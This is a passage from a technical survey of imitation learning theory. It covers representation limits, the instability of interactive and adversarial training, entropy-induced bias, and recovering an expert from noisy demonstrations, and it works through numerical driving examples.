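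They avoid this by adding a condition. At the states the expert visits, choosing freely among all actions may improve on the current policy more than choosing within Π does, and ε_Π is the largest such gap over all candidate rewards and current policies. With unlimited demonstrations, misspecification adds at most Hε_Π to the loss of their algorithm, GUITAR, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They describe this bound as linear in the horizon H, which is accurate only when ε_Π stays roughly constant as H grows, because ε_Π can itself be as large as H.

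GUITAR speeds up practice by restarting the learner partway through a task. Earlier methods restarted from the expert's states, which wastes effort if the learner cannot reach them. For example, a robot placed next to a basketball hoop might learn to dunk even if it can never jump high enough to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend restarting from states that a good policy within Π would visit.

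In a simulated maze with a barrier across the expert's route, GUITAR was the only interactive method tested that found another way to the goal. But in these main experiments, the restart states came from the best policy the learner could represent, which an engineer would not normally have.

OVI, the algorithm Viano and colleagues use to match the expert's return through queries, needs a class that contains the expert's *value function*, the future reward expected after each action if the expert then takes over. The value function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If a driver chooses a side of the obstacle according to the song on the radio, a policy that copies the driver has to recognize songs, but the value function doesn't depend on the song because both sides have the same value.

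OVI learns one step of the trajectory at a time. It runs the policy learned so far to reach that step and asks the expert what to do there. It then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, and takes a mirror-descent step with negative entropy toward the actions with the highest value under that function. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, but also as H⁵/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed loss, so halving ε could take 16 times as many queries. A variant reduces the dependence on ε to 1/ε², but still needs many runs in the environment.

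Viano and colleagues prove that, without queries, even two-step problems with only two candidate value functions can require a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Knowing the reward function instead of the value function is not enough even with queries, because the learner still does not know which actions lead to the rewarding states.

They also tested learners of different sizes in four simple control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as wide as the expert but got worse as it shrank. A simplified version of OVI still performed well with two units per layer. In a separate synthetic task, OVI's return approached the expert's while the distance between their policies stayed the same.

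### When the expert sees more than the learner

A learner can also fail to represent the expert because it lacks information. Suppose the left road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and only the driver knows which. The driver turns left 90% of the time when it is clear and 30% when it is jammed. The learner has to use one probability for both situations. As with fluctuating estimates, the best choice is 60%, the ordinary average, if the expert comes first in the KL divergence, and about 66%, the average in log-odds, if the learner comes first.

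*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) points out that a learner trained to copy an expert that sees the full state may imitate it poorly if the expert acts very differently in states that look the same to the learner. A larger network does not help unless the learner's history reveals the hidden fact, for instance because the learner has seen cars turning back from the left road.

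Asking the expert may not help either. Suppose one of two roads is closed at random. Taking the open road earns 1, taking the closed one earns 0, and reading a sign that shows which is open reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert already knows which road is open, so it never reads the sign. A cloned learner chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, while one that read the sign would earn 0.9. The expert would answer further queries with correct directions but would never advise reading the sign. OVI does not help, because the value of turning left also depends on which road is open, and the learner cannot see that.

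Reinforcement learning with access to the reward could discover the sign, but learning from limited observations takes a lot of computation. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in a theoretical model and in simulated locomotion. Copying an expert that has extra information takes less computation than reinforcement learning without that information, so it can be the better choice when the learner can infer most of what the expert sees.

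## Can training miss the expert even with perfect demonstrations?

A learner can miss the expert's policy because of how it trains, even with unlimited clean demonstrations and an expert who answers every query correctly. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) describes interactive training in which the right policy is an unstable fixed point, so small errors grow. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training in which a standard extra term moves the fixed point. In both cases the learner's behavior changes the target it trains toward, a possibility that Han and colleagues' mirror-descent theorems don't cover.

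### Retraining on the learner's own states

DAgger asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, then retrains the learner after each round on all the answers so far. Cheng and Boots study value aggregation, a wider family of methods whose training objective can also reflect how much return each action loses. Each new policy changes which states the learner reaches, and so changes the next batch of training data.

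The example has two steps. The first state is s₁ = 0, and the first action determines the second state, s₂ = θa₁, where θ is the system's sensitivity. The only cost is (s₂ − a₂)². The expert always chooses an action equal to the current state, so it stays at 0 and its cost is zero. The learner has to use the same number x for both actions, so its cost is (θ − 1)²x². Its best choice is x = 0, which reproduces both of the expert's actions on the expert's own trajectory.

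In round n, the learner's policy x_n takes it to the state θx_n, where the expert's answer is also θx_n. Retraining minimizes the squared distance to all the answers so far, so the next policy is their average:

x_{n+1} = θ(x_1 + … + x_n)/n.

With θ = 10 and a starting value of 1, the policies get steadily worse:

| Round | Policy | Expert's answer | Cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
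| 2 | 10 | 100 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 550 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 2,200 | 3,920,400 |

The expert's answers are all correct. A learner that started at exactly 0 would stay there, but Cheng and Boots start it elsewhere to represent limited numerical precision. With θ = 0.5, the learner's policies are 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, reaching about 0.06 after a hundred rounds.

The averaging rule can also be written as

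x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/n)(θx_n − x_n),

which is the mirror-descent update under the squared distance, with step size 1/n and an estimate of θx_n. These step sizes satisfy all the conditions in Han and colleagues' theorems, and they would bring the learner to any target that stayed still. Here the target is always ten times as far from 0 as the learner is. Other step sizes would not help, because a step of size η multiplies x_n by 1 + η(θ − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive η.

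The example also depends on a limited policy class. The learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's trajectory, but it cannot represent the rule "choose an action equal to the state." If it could choose actions in proportion to the state, one answer from the expert at any nonzero state would be enough to identify the rule. More generally, if the class contains the expert and each round's data determine a unique best policy, DAgger finds the expert after one round, regardless of the sensitivity.

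### The best policy and the last policy

For general problems, Cheng and Boots define the stability constant as θ = β/α, where α measures the curvature of each round's cost around its minimum, and β measures how much the gradient of that cost can change when a different policy collects the states. In the two-step example, θ equals the sensitivity.

The usual guarantee for value aggregation concerns the best policy in the sequence. After N rounds, its average cost per step exceeds the expert's by at most

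ε + (G²/2α)(ln N + 1)/N,

where G limits the size of the gradients and ε is a bound on the average cost of the best single policy over the states from all rounds. In the example the best policy is the first one, so training only makes the learner worse. The bound is also weak there, because no single number comes close to answers of 10, 100 and 550, so ε has to be large.

Cheng and Boots prove a separate bound for the last policy:

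ε′ + ((θe^(1−θ)G)²/2α) N^(2(θ−1)).

A small ε′ only requires a good policy for the states that any one policy visits, so ε′ is never larger than ε. If θ is below 1, the second term goes to zero as N grows and the sequence of policies converges, though sometimes slowly. At θ = 0.9, running a thousand times as many rounds shrinks this term only fourfold. If θ is above 1, the bound grows with N, and the two-step example shows that the cost itself can grow at this rate.

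But a constant above 1 does not always cause divergence. If the first action has the opposite effect, so that s₂ = −10a₁, the constant is still 10. The policies are then 1, −10, 45, −120, 210 and −252 in the first six rounds, then shrink in magnitude and reach exactly 0 in round 12. An engineer who stopped after six rounds would have a very poor policy, even though the process converges.

The difference between the last policy and the best one matters because engineers often keep the last. Finding the best one requires extra test data or a final comparison of every policy in the sequence.

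### Keeping the learner near the expert

Cheng and Boots analyze two ways to restore stability. One is to let the expert take over at random while the learner collects data. If the expert takes each action with probability m in the two-step example, the learner reaches the state θx_n only with probability 1 − m, so the effective sensitivity is (1 − m)θ. For a sensitivity of 10, m has to exceed 0.9 to bring this below 1.

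Their general condition is m > (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T) for a task of T steps. With θ = 2 and T = 100, the expert would have to take more than 99.3% of the actions. The guarantee also includes a penalty of up to twice the largest possible cost per step, so it rules out nothing when m is this high.

The other repair adds w times the learner's error on the expert's own states to the training cost. This reduces the stability constant to θ/(1 + w), so any w above θ − 1 is enough to bring it below 1. In the example, w has to exceed 9, which gives the expert's states more than 90% of the total weight. The guarantee for the last policy gets looser by a factor of 1 + w, or by less if the added error limits the learner's cost.

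A stable fixed point can still perform badly. Suppose a constant push changes the second state to s₂ = 10a₁ + 9. The learner could still avoid all cost by choosing x = −1. But the expert chooses 0 and then 9, so a penalty with w = 19 pulls the learner toward 9, and the policies converge to 18. The cost there is 29,241, compared with 8,100 for copying the expert's second action. The guarantee requires that some policy always do well on the learner's and expert's states together, so it doesn't cover this case.

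Interactive training can still be much better than cloning. Xia, Li and Mou (2026) study a simulated plasma in which small disturbances can grow exponentially, in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*. They prove that a policy with an arbitrarily small cloning error can let the electric field grow exponentially, whereas a small error on the learner's own states keeps the growth polynomial for a long time. In their simulation, cloning from 1,200 expert trajectories delayed the instability but did not prevent it. A learner that started with 400 expert trajectories and added 800 from one round of DAgger stayed closer to the expert for longer.

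Xia and colleagues' theorem assumes that training has found a policy with a small error on the states it visits. They treat finding such a policy as a fixed-point problem and mix the expert into data collection for stability, but they leave the question of whether the repeated rounds converge to future work.

### How an entropy bonus moves the balance point

Adversarial imitation is meant to reach a state where the learner's policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half for every state and action. Luo and colleagues show that training generally does not settle there if the learner also receives an entropy bonus, even with unlimited data and networks that can represent any policy.

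Suppose there is one state and the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. As before, the reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the demonstrations. When the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 1/2 for both actions, so both earn ln 2. But the entropy bonus is highest for an even split, so the learner moves away from the expert's policy.

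Let λ be the weight on entropy and x the learner's probability of the first action. The best discriminator gives an action the reward ln(1 + π_E(a)/π(a)). Because the probabilities must sum to one, the learner can only trade one action against the other, and it stops when

ln(1 + 0.9/x) − λ ln x = ln(1 + 0.1/(1 − x)) − λ ln(1 − x).

At λ = 0.1, both sides equal about 0.732 when x is 0.859, so the balance point is (0.859, 0.141). The shift grows with the entropy weight:

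| Entropy weight λ | Balance point |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.900, 0.100) |
| 0.01 | (0.896, 0.104) |
| 0.1 | (0.859, 0.141) |
| 1 | (0.650, 0.350) |

For small λ, the learner's log-odds fall short of the expert's by a fraction of about 2λ. More demonstrations do not reduce this gap, because the equation already uses the expert's true probabilities.

Ho and Ermon's 2016 objective already implied this result. They minimize the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus the learner's entropy. The minimum usually gives up some of the match to the expert in exchange for more entropy. Their theorem about perfect matching applies when the reward is unrestricted, since it can then include a λ ln π_E term that exactly cancels the effect of the entropy bonus.

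An entropy bonus need not move the learner away from the expert's policy. In the methods of Jeon and colleagues and of Han and colleagues, the reward includes the logarithm of the estimated expert policy, so the expert's usual actions still earn more reward after the learner has matched the expert. In Ho and Ermon's method, the reward depends only on how the two policies differ, so this advantage disappears when they match and no longer offsets the entropy bonus.

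A lemma in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) limits the damage when imitation is treated as a game between a policy and a discriminator. If training with entropy weight λ comes within δ of equilibrium, the policy is within

Q√(2δ/λ) + λT(ln|A| + ln|S|)

of equilibrium in the game without the bonus, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and Q measures the scale of the payoffs. A larger λ increases the second term, but a smaller one makes incomplete training more costly. The lemma limits the loss in the game and does not directly limit the distance between policies.

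### What the proof leaves out

Luo and colleagues model training as *gradient flow* in function space, where every probability and discriminator output changes continuously and independently. This simplification leaves out the finite steps and shared parameters of real networks, but their conclusion about the entropy bonus depends little on it, because the one-state calculation uses only the balance of incentives. The conclusion does have exceptions, such as an expert that already chooses uniformly in every state.

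The proof in the paper's appendix averages over the learner's first action when it should hold that action fixed, so the remaining formula depends only on how actions change later states. With a single state, the formula gives zero, which suggests that the learner would stay at the expert's policy. But in the direct calculation, the entropy terms for the two actions differ by λ ln 9, so the learner moves away from it.

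They then simplify the problem to a single step, in which the policy changes according to

dπ/dt = −p(ln D + λ ln π + λ).

Here p is the probability of the state, and D is now the probability that the action came from the learner. This equation does not subtract the average over actions or make the probabilities sum to one. At D = ½ with no entropy bonus, it increases the probability of every action at a rate of p ln 2, which is impossible for actual probabilities. The expert's policy is therefore not an equilibrium of the one-step system even at λ = 0, although Luo and colleagues correctly conclude that it is one in the full problem.

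### The controller

To repair the one-step system, Luo and colleagues add *controllers*, which are terms used in engineering to steer a system toward a desired state. Their controller for the discriminator, −k(D − ½), pushes its output toward one half. Their controller for the policy cancels the unwanted terms at the expert's policy, including the spurious ln 2. They prove that, for suitable settings, a system that starts close enough to the desired state converges to it.

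The policy controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator part, as a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)². Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee.

The table below shows the penalty's effect in the one-state example. The second column gives the balance point with λ = 0.1. The third gives how far the learner overshoots the expert, as a share of a small initial error. It assumes that there is no entropy bonus and that the policy and the discriminator follow their gradients at the same rate.

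| Penalty weight k | Probability of the first action at balance | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.859 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.850 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.777 | almost none |

Without C-GAIL's penalty, the learner in this example overshoots because the discriminator still reflects an earlier policy. The penalty damps this oscillation by making the discriminator's output return to one half faster. But it also weakens the reward for matching the expert, so the entropy bonus moves the learner farther from the expert's policy.

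In their experiments the improvement in stability was large. These are the average returns on simulated bodies:

| Body | Expert | Ho and Ermon's method | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Walker2d | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to a more data-efficient adversarial method, it learned about five times faster on Hopper and oscillated about a tenth as much on Ant. By the end of training, the learner's state distribution was less than half as far from the expert's on all five bodies tested. The penalty raised the average score in four of five Atari games and lowered it in the fifth, Seaquest.

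With a third method, the penalty reduced the return on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207. This was an improvement for imitation because it brought the return closer to the expert's 4,228.

None of these tests compared the learner's action probabilities with the expert's at different values of λ, so the results do not show that C-GAIL removes the shift caused by entropy. It is more likely that the entropy bonus was small in these tests and that oscillation caused most of the error.

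### Other ways to steady adversarial training

Adversarial imitation still had a reputation for instability when Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked for a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. A language model proposed formulas, and an evolutionary search kept those whose learners ended closest to the expert. The winning formula, tested on a simplified version of Space Invaders, reduced the distance to the expert's trajectories by 20% compared with Ho and Ermon's reward.

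The new reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for nearly random behavior, while Ho and Ermon's reward still encourages it. Chirra and colleagues found that the new reward also led to more decisive policies. However, it beat Ho and Ermon's reward under only three of five ways of regularizing the discriminator, and it has no convergence guarantee. It depends only on the ratio between the expert's and the learner's behavior, so it is the same for every action once the two match. An entropy bonus would then still move the learner away from the expert's policy.

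Changing λ during training is another option. *Situated GAIL* (2019) starts with a weak entropy term and strengthens it later, because a discriminator can easily recognize a high-entropy policy. In the one-state example, this schedule would move the learner away from the expert late in training, while reducing λ over time would bring the learner closer.

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) measured instability as the average gap between each episode's return and a smoothed return curve. Its method, RAIL, fluctuated less than Ho and Ermon's method on three robot bodies but more on Ant, where the average gap was 14.8 for RAIL and 10.1 for Ho and Ermon's method.

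### Teachers whose guidance depends on the student

Language models face similar problems in on-policy distillation, where a fixed teacher model has to judge whatever text the student writes. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested this by having a teacher finish mathematics solutions that a much smaller student had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when it continued its own text.

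This weakens the correction where the student has drifted farthest. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, accuracy improved as the maximum answer length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, leveled off around 16,000 and fell at 39,000. They describe a cycle in which poor guidance causes more drift, which makes the guidance worse. Their evidence for the cycle is modest, because the point at which the teacher's guidance collapsed moved only from about 7,430 to 7,040 tokens during training. A reward for tokens that keep the teacher confident at the next step raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one competition test at the longest length.

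Whether such training settles also depends on how far apart the student and teacher start. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), a student improved steadily with a teacher from its own model family. With a teacher from another family, its gradients stayed very large and it moved far from its initial behavior within about 100 steps. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a gain of 16.2 points in one setting and a collapse in another, where the student learned a narrow set of faulty responses that the teacher scored highly. That student followed its training signal closely, so a better optimizer would not have prevented the failure.

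*DTDD* (2026) uses a fix much like Cheng and Boots's mixing. When a student's answer diverges too far, the teacher writes the rest, and the student learns that part by cloning. This tends to help if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn from the teacher's continuation. As with mixing, the teacher has to step in often enough to guide the student but not so often that the student stops practicing on its own text.

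## Can the expert be recovered from noisy demonstrations, and at what cost?

With unlimited noisy data, a cloning learner settles on the mixture p = (1 − q)π_E + qν, so recovering the expert means working backward from p. Many different experts fit the same p equally well, so correction methods need either an assumption about the noise or more information, such as who gave each demonstration or how the expert answers new questions. When the assumption is false, a learner can converge to the wrong policy while its training loss looks normal.

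### Different experts behind the same log

Suppose a log shows left turns 74% of the time, and a coin flip replaced some of the driver's choices. The driver's own probability x satisfies 0.74 = (1 − q)x + 0.5q, which has a different solution for each noise rate:

| Noise rate q | Driver's chance of a left turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 90% |
| 0.52 | 100% |

More data would confirm the 74% but could not help determine which row is correct. If the kind of noise is also unknown, any driver could have produced this log. Even a driver who always chose to turn right would produce it if slips of the hand turned the car left 74% of the time. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* gives a general version of the problem, in which a deterministic expert with a high noise rate produces exactly the same data as a partly random expert with a lower noise rate.

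If q and ν are known, the learner can solve for the expert:

π_E = (p − qν)/(1 − q).

Dividing by 1 − q magnifies any sampling error in p. For the 80% driver with 20% coin flips, the corrected estimate needs nearly twice as many turns as clean data for the same accuracy. The increase is much larger for rare actions. With clean data, about 300 turns are usually enough to distinguish a driver who turns right 1% of the time from one who never does, because a single right turn rules out the second driver. With 20% coin flips, the two drivers turn right 10.8% and 10% of the time, and separating those rates by two standard deviations takes roughly 6,000 turns.

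### Assuming that most of the data are good

If a log mixes trips by a good driver and a bad one, a model that treats the bad driver as the expert fits the log just as well as one that treats the good driver as the expert. Tangkaratt and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the expert supplied more than half of the data.

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator ordinarily separates the demonstrations from the learner's behavior, so the learner earns rewards for copying both the good driver and the bad one. The RIL-Co method fills half of the learner's side with suspected bad demonstrations. The bad driver's behavior then appears on both sides, and the discriminator is less likely to reward it.

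Let m be the share of the learner's behavior that matches the expert's, and suppose the rest matches the bad driver's. Tangkaratt and colleagues use a symmetric loss, meaning that the penalties for giving an example one label and the opposite label always add up to the same constant. The discriminator's loss on the mixed data is then

(1 − q − m/2) × (its loss at separating the expert from the bad driver) + a constant.

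As long as the first factor is positive, the mixed data lead to the same discriminator as correctly labeled data would. The factor is smallest, at ½ − q, when the learner fully matches the expert, so the guarantee needs q to be below one half. With q = 0.6, the factor reaches zero at m = 0.8. Beyond that, the discriminator would start to reward the bad driver's behavior, so the learner could not exceed about 80% expert behavior.

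This calculation also assumes accurate examples of bad behavior, but RIL-Co has to estimate which data are bad. It trains two discriminators on separate halves of the log, and each selects suspected bad data for the other. This makes each discriminator less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated bodies, combining 10,000 recorded steps by an expert with up to 7,500 steps by five weaker policies. RIL-Co performed best when the weaker policies supplied 20% or more of the data, while Ho and Ermon's method tended to do better on clean data. A rival method called VILD assumes that bad demonstrations are expert actions plus Gaussian noise. This assumption was false for the weaker policies, and VILD did poorly even when they supplied only 9% of the data. When the bad data for the Ant body did fit the assumption, VILD performed about as well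 as RIL-Co.

### Knowing who gave each demonstration

A majority is unnecessary if the log identifies the demonstrators and they differ in skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model demonstrator i as a mixture of the ideal policy and uniformly random choice:

π_i(a | s) = g_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − g_i(s))/A.

Here A is the number of actions and g_i(s) is the demonstrator's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. The method estimates the policy and the skills together by maximum likelihood. In grid worlds, robot manipulation and chess endgames, it beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average reward improvement of 7%.

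Knowing who gave each demonstration does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose one driver turns left 74% of the time and another 65%. An ideal policy of turning left 80% of the time fits if their skills are 0.8 and 0.5, but so does one of always turning left if their skills are 0.48 and 0.3. Beliaev and colleagues prove that links between states can rule out such alternatives. If each driver's skill at one junction follows from their skill at others, the model cannot fit a different policy by lowering everyone's skill at that junction alone. The proof assumes the links are known, but in practice the method has to learn them.

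The method can also rank demonstrators in the wrong order if their errors are not uniform. Suppose two drivers both aim to turn left 80% of the time, but errors replace 20% of one driver's choices and 40% of the other's with left turns. They then turn left 84% and 88% of the time. The model assumes uniform errors, which can only pull a driver toward 50%, so it infers that the ideal policy turns left at least 88% of the time and ranks the driver who makes more errors as more skilled.

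Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow errors with a pattern. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviors, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If one demonstrator is usually right and another usually wrong, actions typical of the first are more likely to be optimal, and a formula converts the classifier's predictions into a score for each pair. The model would fit the data equally well with "optimal" and "suboptimal" swapped, so an expert has to judge a few pairs, or even just one, to show which is which. In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal data, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data was optimal, which would violate RIL-Co's majority assumption.

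If all the demonstrators are equally skilled, the classifier has no differences in skill to learn from. Overlap between optimal and suboptimal behavior causes a subtler error, because the algorithm estimates each demonstrator's share of optimal behavior by counting the pairs that score above one half. Suppose optimal behavior is to turn left 80% of the time, suboptimal behavior is to turn left 40% of the time, and the dataset contains equal amounts of both. Every left turn then scores above one half and every right turn below it. Even with perfect scores, the algorithm would estimate a share of 76% for a driver whose true share is 90%, and 44% for one whose true share is 10%.

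Correct scores do not guarantee the right policy either. Pan and colleagues point out that a learner rewarded for high scores may concentrate on the highest-scoring actions, which at this junction would mean always turning left.

### Earlier states as instruments

Noise that persists from one step to the next needs a different correction. In the wind model of Swamy and colleagues, a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}, cloning fails because the car's current position s_t partly reflects the gust u_{t−1}, which is still blowing. Their remedy uses the previous state, s_{t−1}, as an *instrument*, a variable that helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the noise in the current action. The car reached s_{t−1} before the gust u_{t−1} began, so

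E[a_t | s_{t−1}] = E[π_E(s_t) | s_{t−1}].

The learner looks for a policy that satisfies this equation for every previous state, instead of fitting a_t to s_t directly. When the expert steers by −k s_t, the solution is a ratio of covariances:

−k = Cov(a_t, s_{t−1}) / Cov(s_t, s_{t−1}).

For k = 1 and gusts with variance σ², the numerator is −σ² and the denominator is σ², so the learner recovers the expert's full correction of −1. Ordinary regression gives −0.5.

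Using the previous position instead of the current one makes the estimate noisier, because it is a weaker predictor. The correlation between the two positions is 1 − k/2, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly with the inverse square of that correlation. The variance is multiplied by about 4 at k = 1 and by about 400 at k = 1.9, where successive positions are almost uncorrelated.

Choosing the instrument also requires knowing how long the noise lasts. If each gust affects three successive actions instead of two, the previous position already contains part of the noise in the current action. For k = 1, using that position as the instrument gives −0.5, which is closer to the correct −1 than the −0.33 from regression. The position two steps back gives −1, but its correlation with the current position is only one third.

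### Using the good part of a bad demonstration

RIL-Co is designed to ignore bad demonstrations, but these can still contain useful behavior. For example, a driver may take the right route with jerky steering, or steer smoothly to the wrong place. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) trains selectively on such data. It uses a *diffusion policy*, which plans a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. In training, the network receives recorded action sequences with varying amounts of added noise and learns to predict the originals. The high-noise stages determine the overall plan, and the low-noise stages the fine movements.

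The method therefore uses the bad data only when the added noise is above one threshold or below another. Above the upper threshold, the noise hides the difference between good and bad sequences. If D is the largest distance between any two sequences, noise with standard deviation σ reduces the total variation distance between the good and bad distributions to at most D/(2σ) of its original value. With σ = 5D, at most 10% remains. Below the lower threshold, the prediction for each action depends mainly on the actions just before and after it, so the learner can still learn to drive smoothly from a demonstration that goes to the wrong place.

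Wei and colleagues' method relies on a small set of demonstrations known to be good. They added data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot episodes of mixed quality. On two real-robot tasks, the method outperformed ordinary training on the combined data by up to 33%. But if the bad demonstrations differ from the good ones in both their plans and their fine movements, they may contain little that is safe to use. Thresholds that admit too much data also bring back the bias of an ordinary mixture.

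*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the moments when a human operator retries a failed movement to train a value model, which estimates how far the task has progressed. An annotator marks only the start of each correction, and the model is trained to lower its estimate before the mark and raise it afterward. Cloning then gives more weight to short sequences of actions during which the estimate rises. On four robot tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 41% for plain cloning, 63% for weighting by an ordinary progress estimate, and 80% for the retry-based method.

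Weighted cloning converges to a policy proportional to p(a | s) w(s, a), where w(s, a) is the average weight of action a in state s. Qin and colleagues found that their method gave known bad sequences an average weight of 0.11. If 20% of recorded actions were mistakes with that weight, and the others had a weight of 0.5, the learner would make mistakes about 5% of the time. The method can fail when the operator's correction does not work, because the value model may still score the correction as an improvement, and cloning would then give it more weight.

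### Correcting a fixed log for known noise

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies what recovery requires over whole trajectories. It starts with the easiest case, in which the learner knows both the noise rate q and the noise source ν. Cloning then needs only a small change: the learner still maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions, but computes it under (1 − q)π + qν instead of π. For the log with 74% left turns and 20% coin flips, this recovers the driver's true rate of 80% left turns.

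The corrected method is consistent. For deterministic policies in a finite class Π, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the clean expert's is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(1 − q)^(−H−2) × ln(|Π|/δ)/N.

The first factor is the penalty for noise, and the second is the clean-data rate. For a horizon of H = 50, the penalty is about 3 when q = 0.02 and about 240 when q = 0.1. It becomes severe once q is well above 1/H, when most demonstrations contain at least one error.

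The paper proves that some problems really are this hard, with an example that is easy to translate into driving. Suppose a route has H junctions, and any wrong turn before the last one leads to a closed yard. Two possible experts behave identically until the last junction, where one turns left and the other right. A slip replaces each choice with probability q. Before the last junction a slip always leads to the yard, and at the last junction it is a coin flip. The learner knows all of this except which expert it has. With q = 0.1, the log fills up with useless trips:

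| Junctions | Chance that a trip reaches the last one | Trips for each useful record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.57% | 175 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 34,000 |

One clean trip would identify the expert, but the noisy trips that end in the yard look the same whichever expert is driving, so no analysis of them can reveal which one it was. Every method that uses a fixed log, including corrected cloning, therefore needs exponentially many trips.

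### Asking the noisy expert about the learner's own states

Now suppose the learner drives and asks the same noisy expert for advice at each junction. If the expert slips, the learner gets one wrong answer but can stay on the route, because it does not have to follow the advice. It already knows the turns on which the two possible experts agree, so it reaches the last junction every time. The expert's answer there is right 95% of the time, and the majority of three answers is right more than 99% of the time, however long the route is.

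Rajaraman and colleagues showed that querying a noise-free expert does not improve the worst case, because the learner can do no better than follow the expert's answers. But if the expert is noisy, following its answers reproduces the same errors that spoil the recorded demonstrations.

For general problems, the paper proposes an algorithm called NAIL. It begins with equal weights on all the policies in Π. In each round, the learner acts according to the weighted mixture, and the noisy expert says what it would do in each state the learner visits. NAIL then multiplies each policy's weight by

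(∏ π_q(a′_h | s_h))^(1/H),

where a′_h is the expert's answer at step h and π_q is the policy with the known noise added. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the noisy version of the policy gives to the expert's answers. After n rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. Its expected squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of order

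H/(1 − q) × √(ln|Π|/n).

For a given accuracy, the number of rounds therefore grows as H². Going from 50 steps to 100 quadruples the number of rounds, whereas with q = 0.1 it multiplies the factor (1 − q)^(−H) for a fixed log by about 190.

Some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable if the expert acts randomly. The paper proves a lower bound of order qH/((1 − q)²ε²) rounds for an allowed loss of ε. Its example relies on rare actions, which noise hides just as coin flips hid the driver's occasional right turns. The horizon can drop out if, for some moderate constant κ, the noise gives each action that the expert or a competing policy might take at most κ times the sum of the probabilities those two policies give it. Deterministic policies always satisfy this with κ = 1, because any action one of them takes has probability 1. The paper's horizon-free algorithm for this case scales poorly,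 with the number of policies instead of its logarithm. For 2^21 policies, that is a factor of about two million instead of 15.

### Unknown noise and a deterministic expert

NAIL needs to know q and ν to compute its weights. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, needs only upper limits on the noise, but it requires the expert and all the candidate policies to be deterministic. Let q_max be the highest possible noise rate and ν_max the highest probability that the noise source gives to any one action. The condition is

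q_max(1 + ν_max) < 1.

In each state, the expert's true action makes up at least a fraction 1 − q_max of the answers, and any other action makes up at most q_max ν_max. The condition makes the first fraction larger than the second, so the most common answer is the expert's action. This requires q_max to be below 1/2 if the noise always produces the same wrong action, below 2/3 if it is a coin flip between two actions, and below about 0.99 if it is uniform over 100 actions.

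NAILGUN raises a policy's weight by a fixed factor for every answer it predicts, and the learner takes the action with the most total weight. Whenever the learner departs from the expert somewhere on a trip, at least half of the weight is on policies that were wrong somewhere on that trip. The expected weight of those policies relative to the expert's then falls by a constant factor that does not depend on the length of the trip. The number of rounds is therefore of order

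ln|Π| / (ε(1 − q_max(1 + ν_max))²),

with no horizon in it. With coin flips, raising q_max from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies this number by about 30.

The method needs both conditions. If a slip always turns the car left and happens 60% of the time, the most common answer is left even when the driver wants to turn right, and more queries only strengthen the evidence for the wrong turn. The method also cannot recover the 80% driver's policy, because that driver is not deterministic.

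### Tests with language models

The experiments in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* use simplified versions of NAIL, trained by gradient descent, that resemble on-policy distillation. The main difference is that the student model generates text by always picking the most probable token, whereas in standard on-policy distillation it samples each token from its own probabilities.

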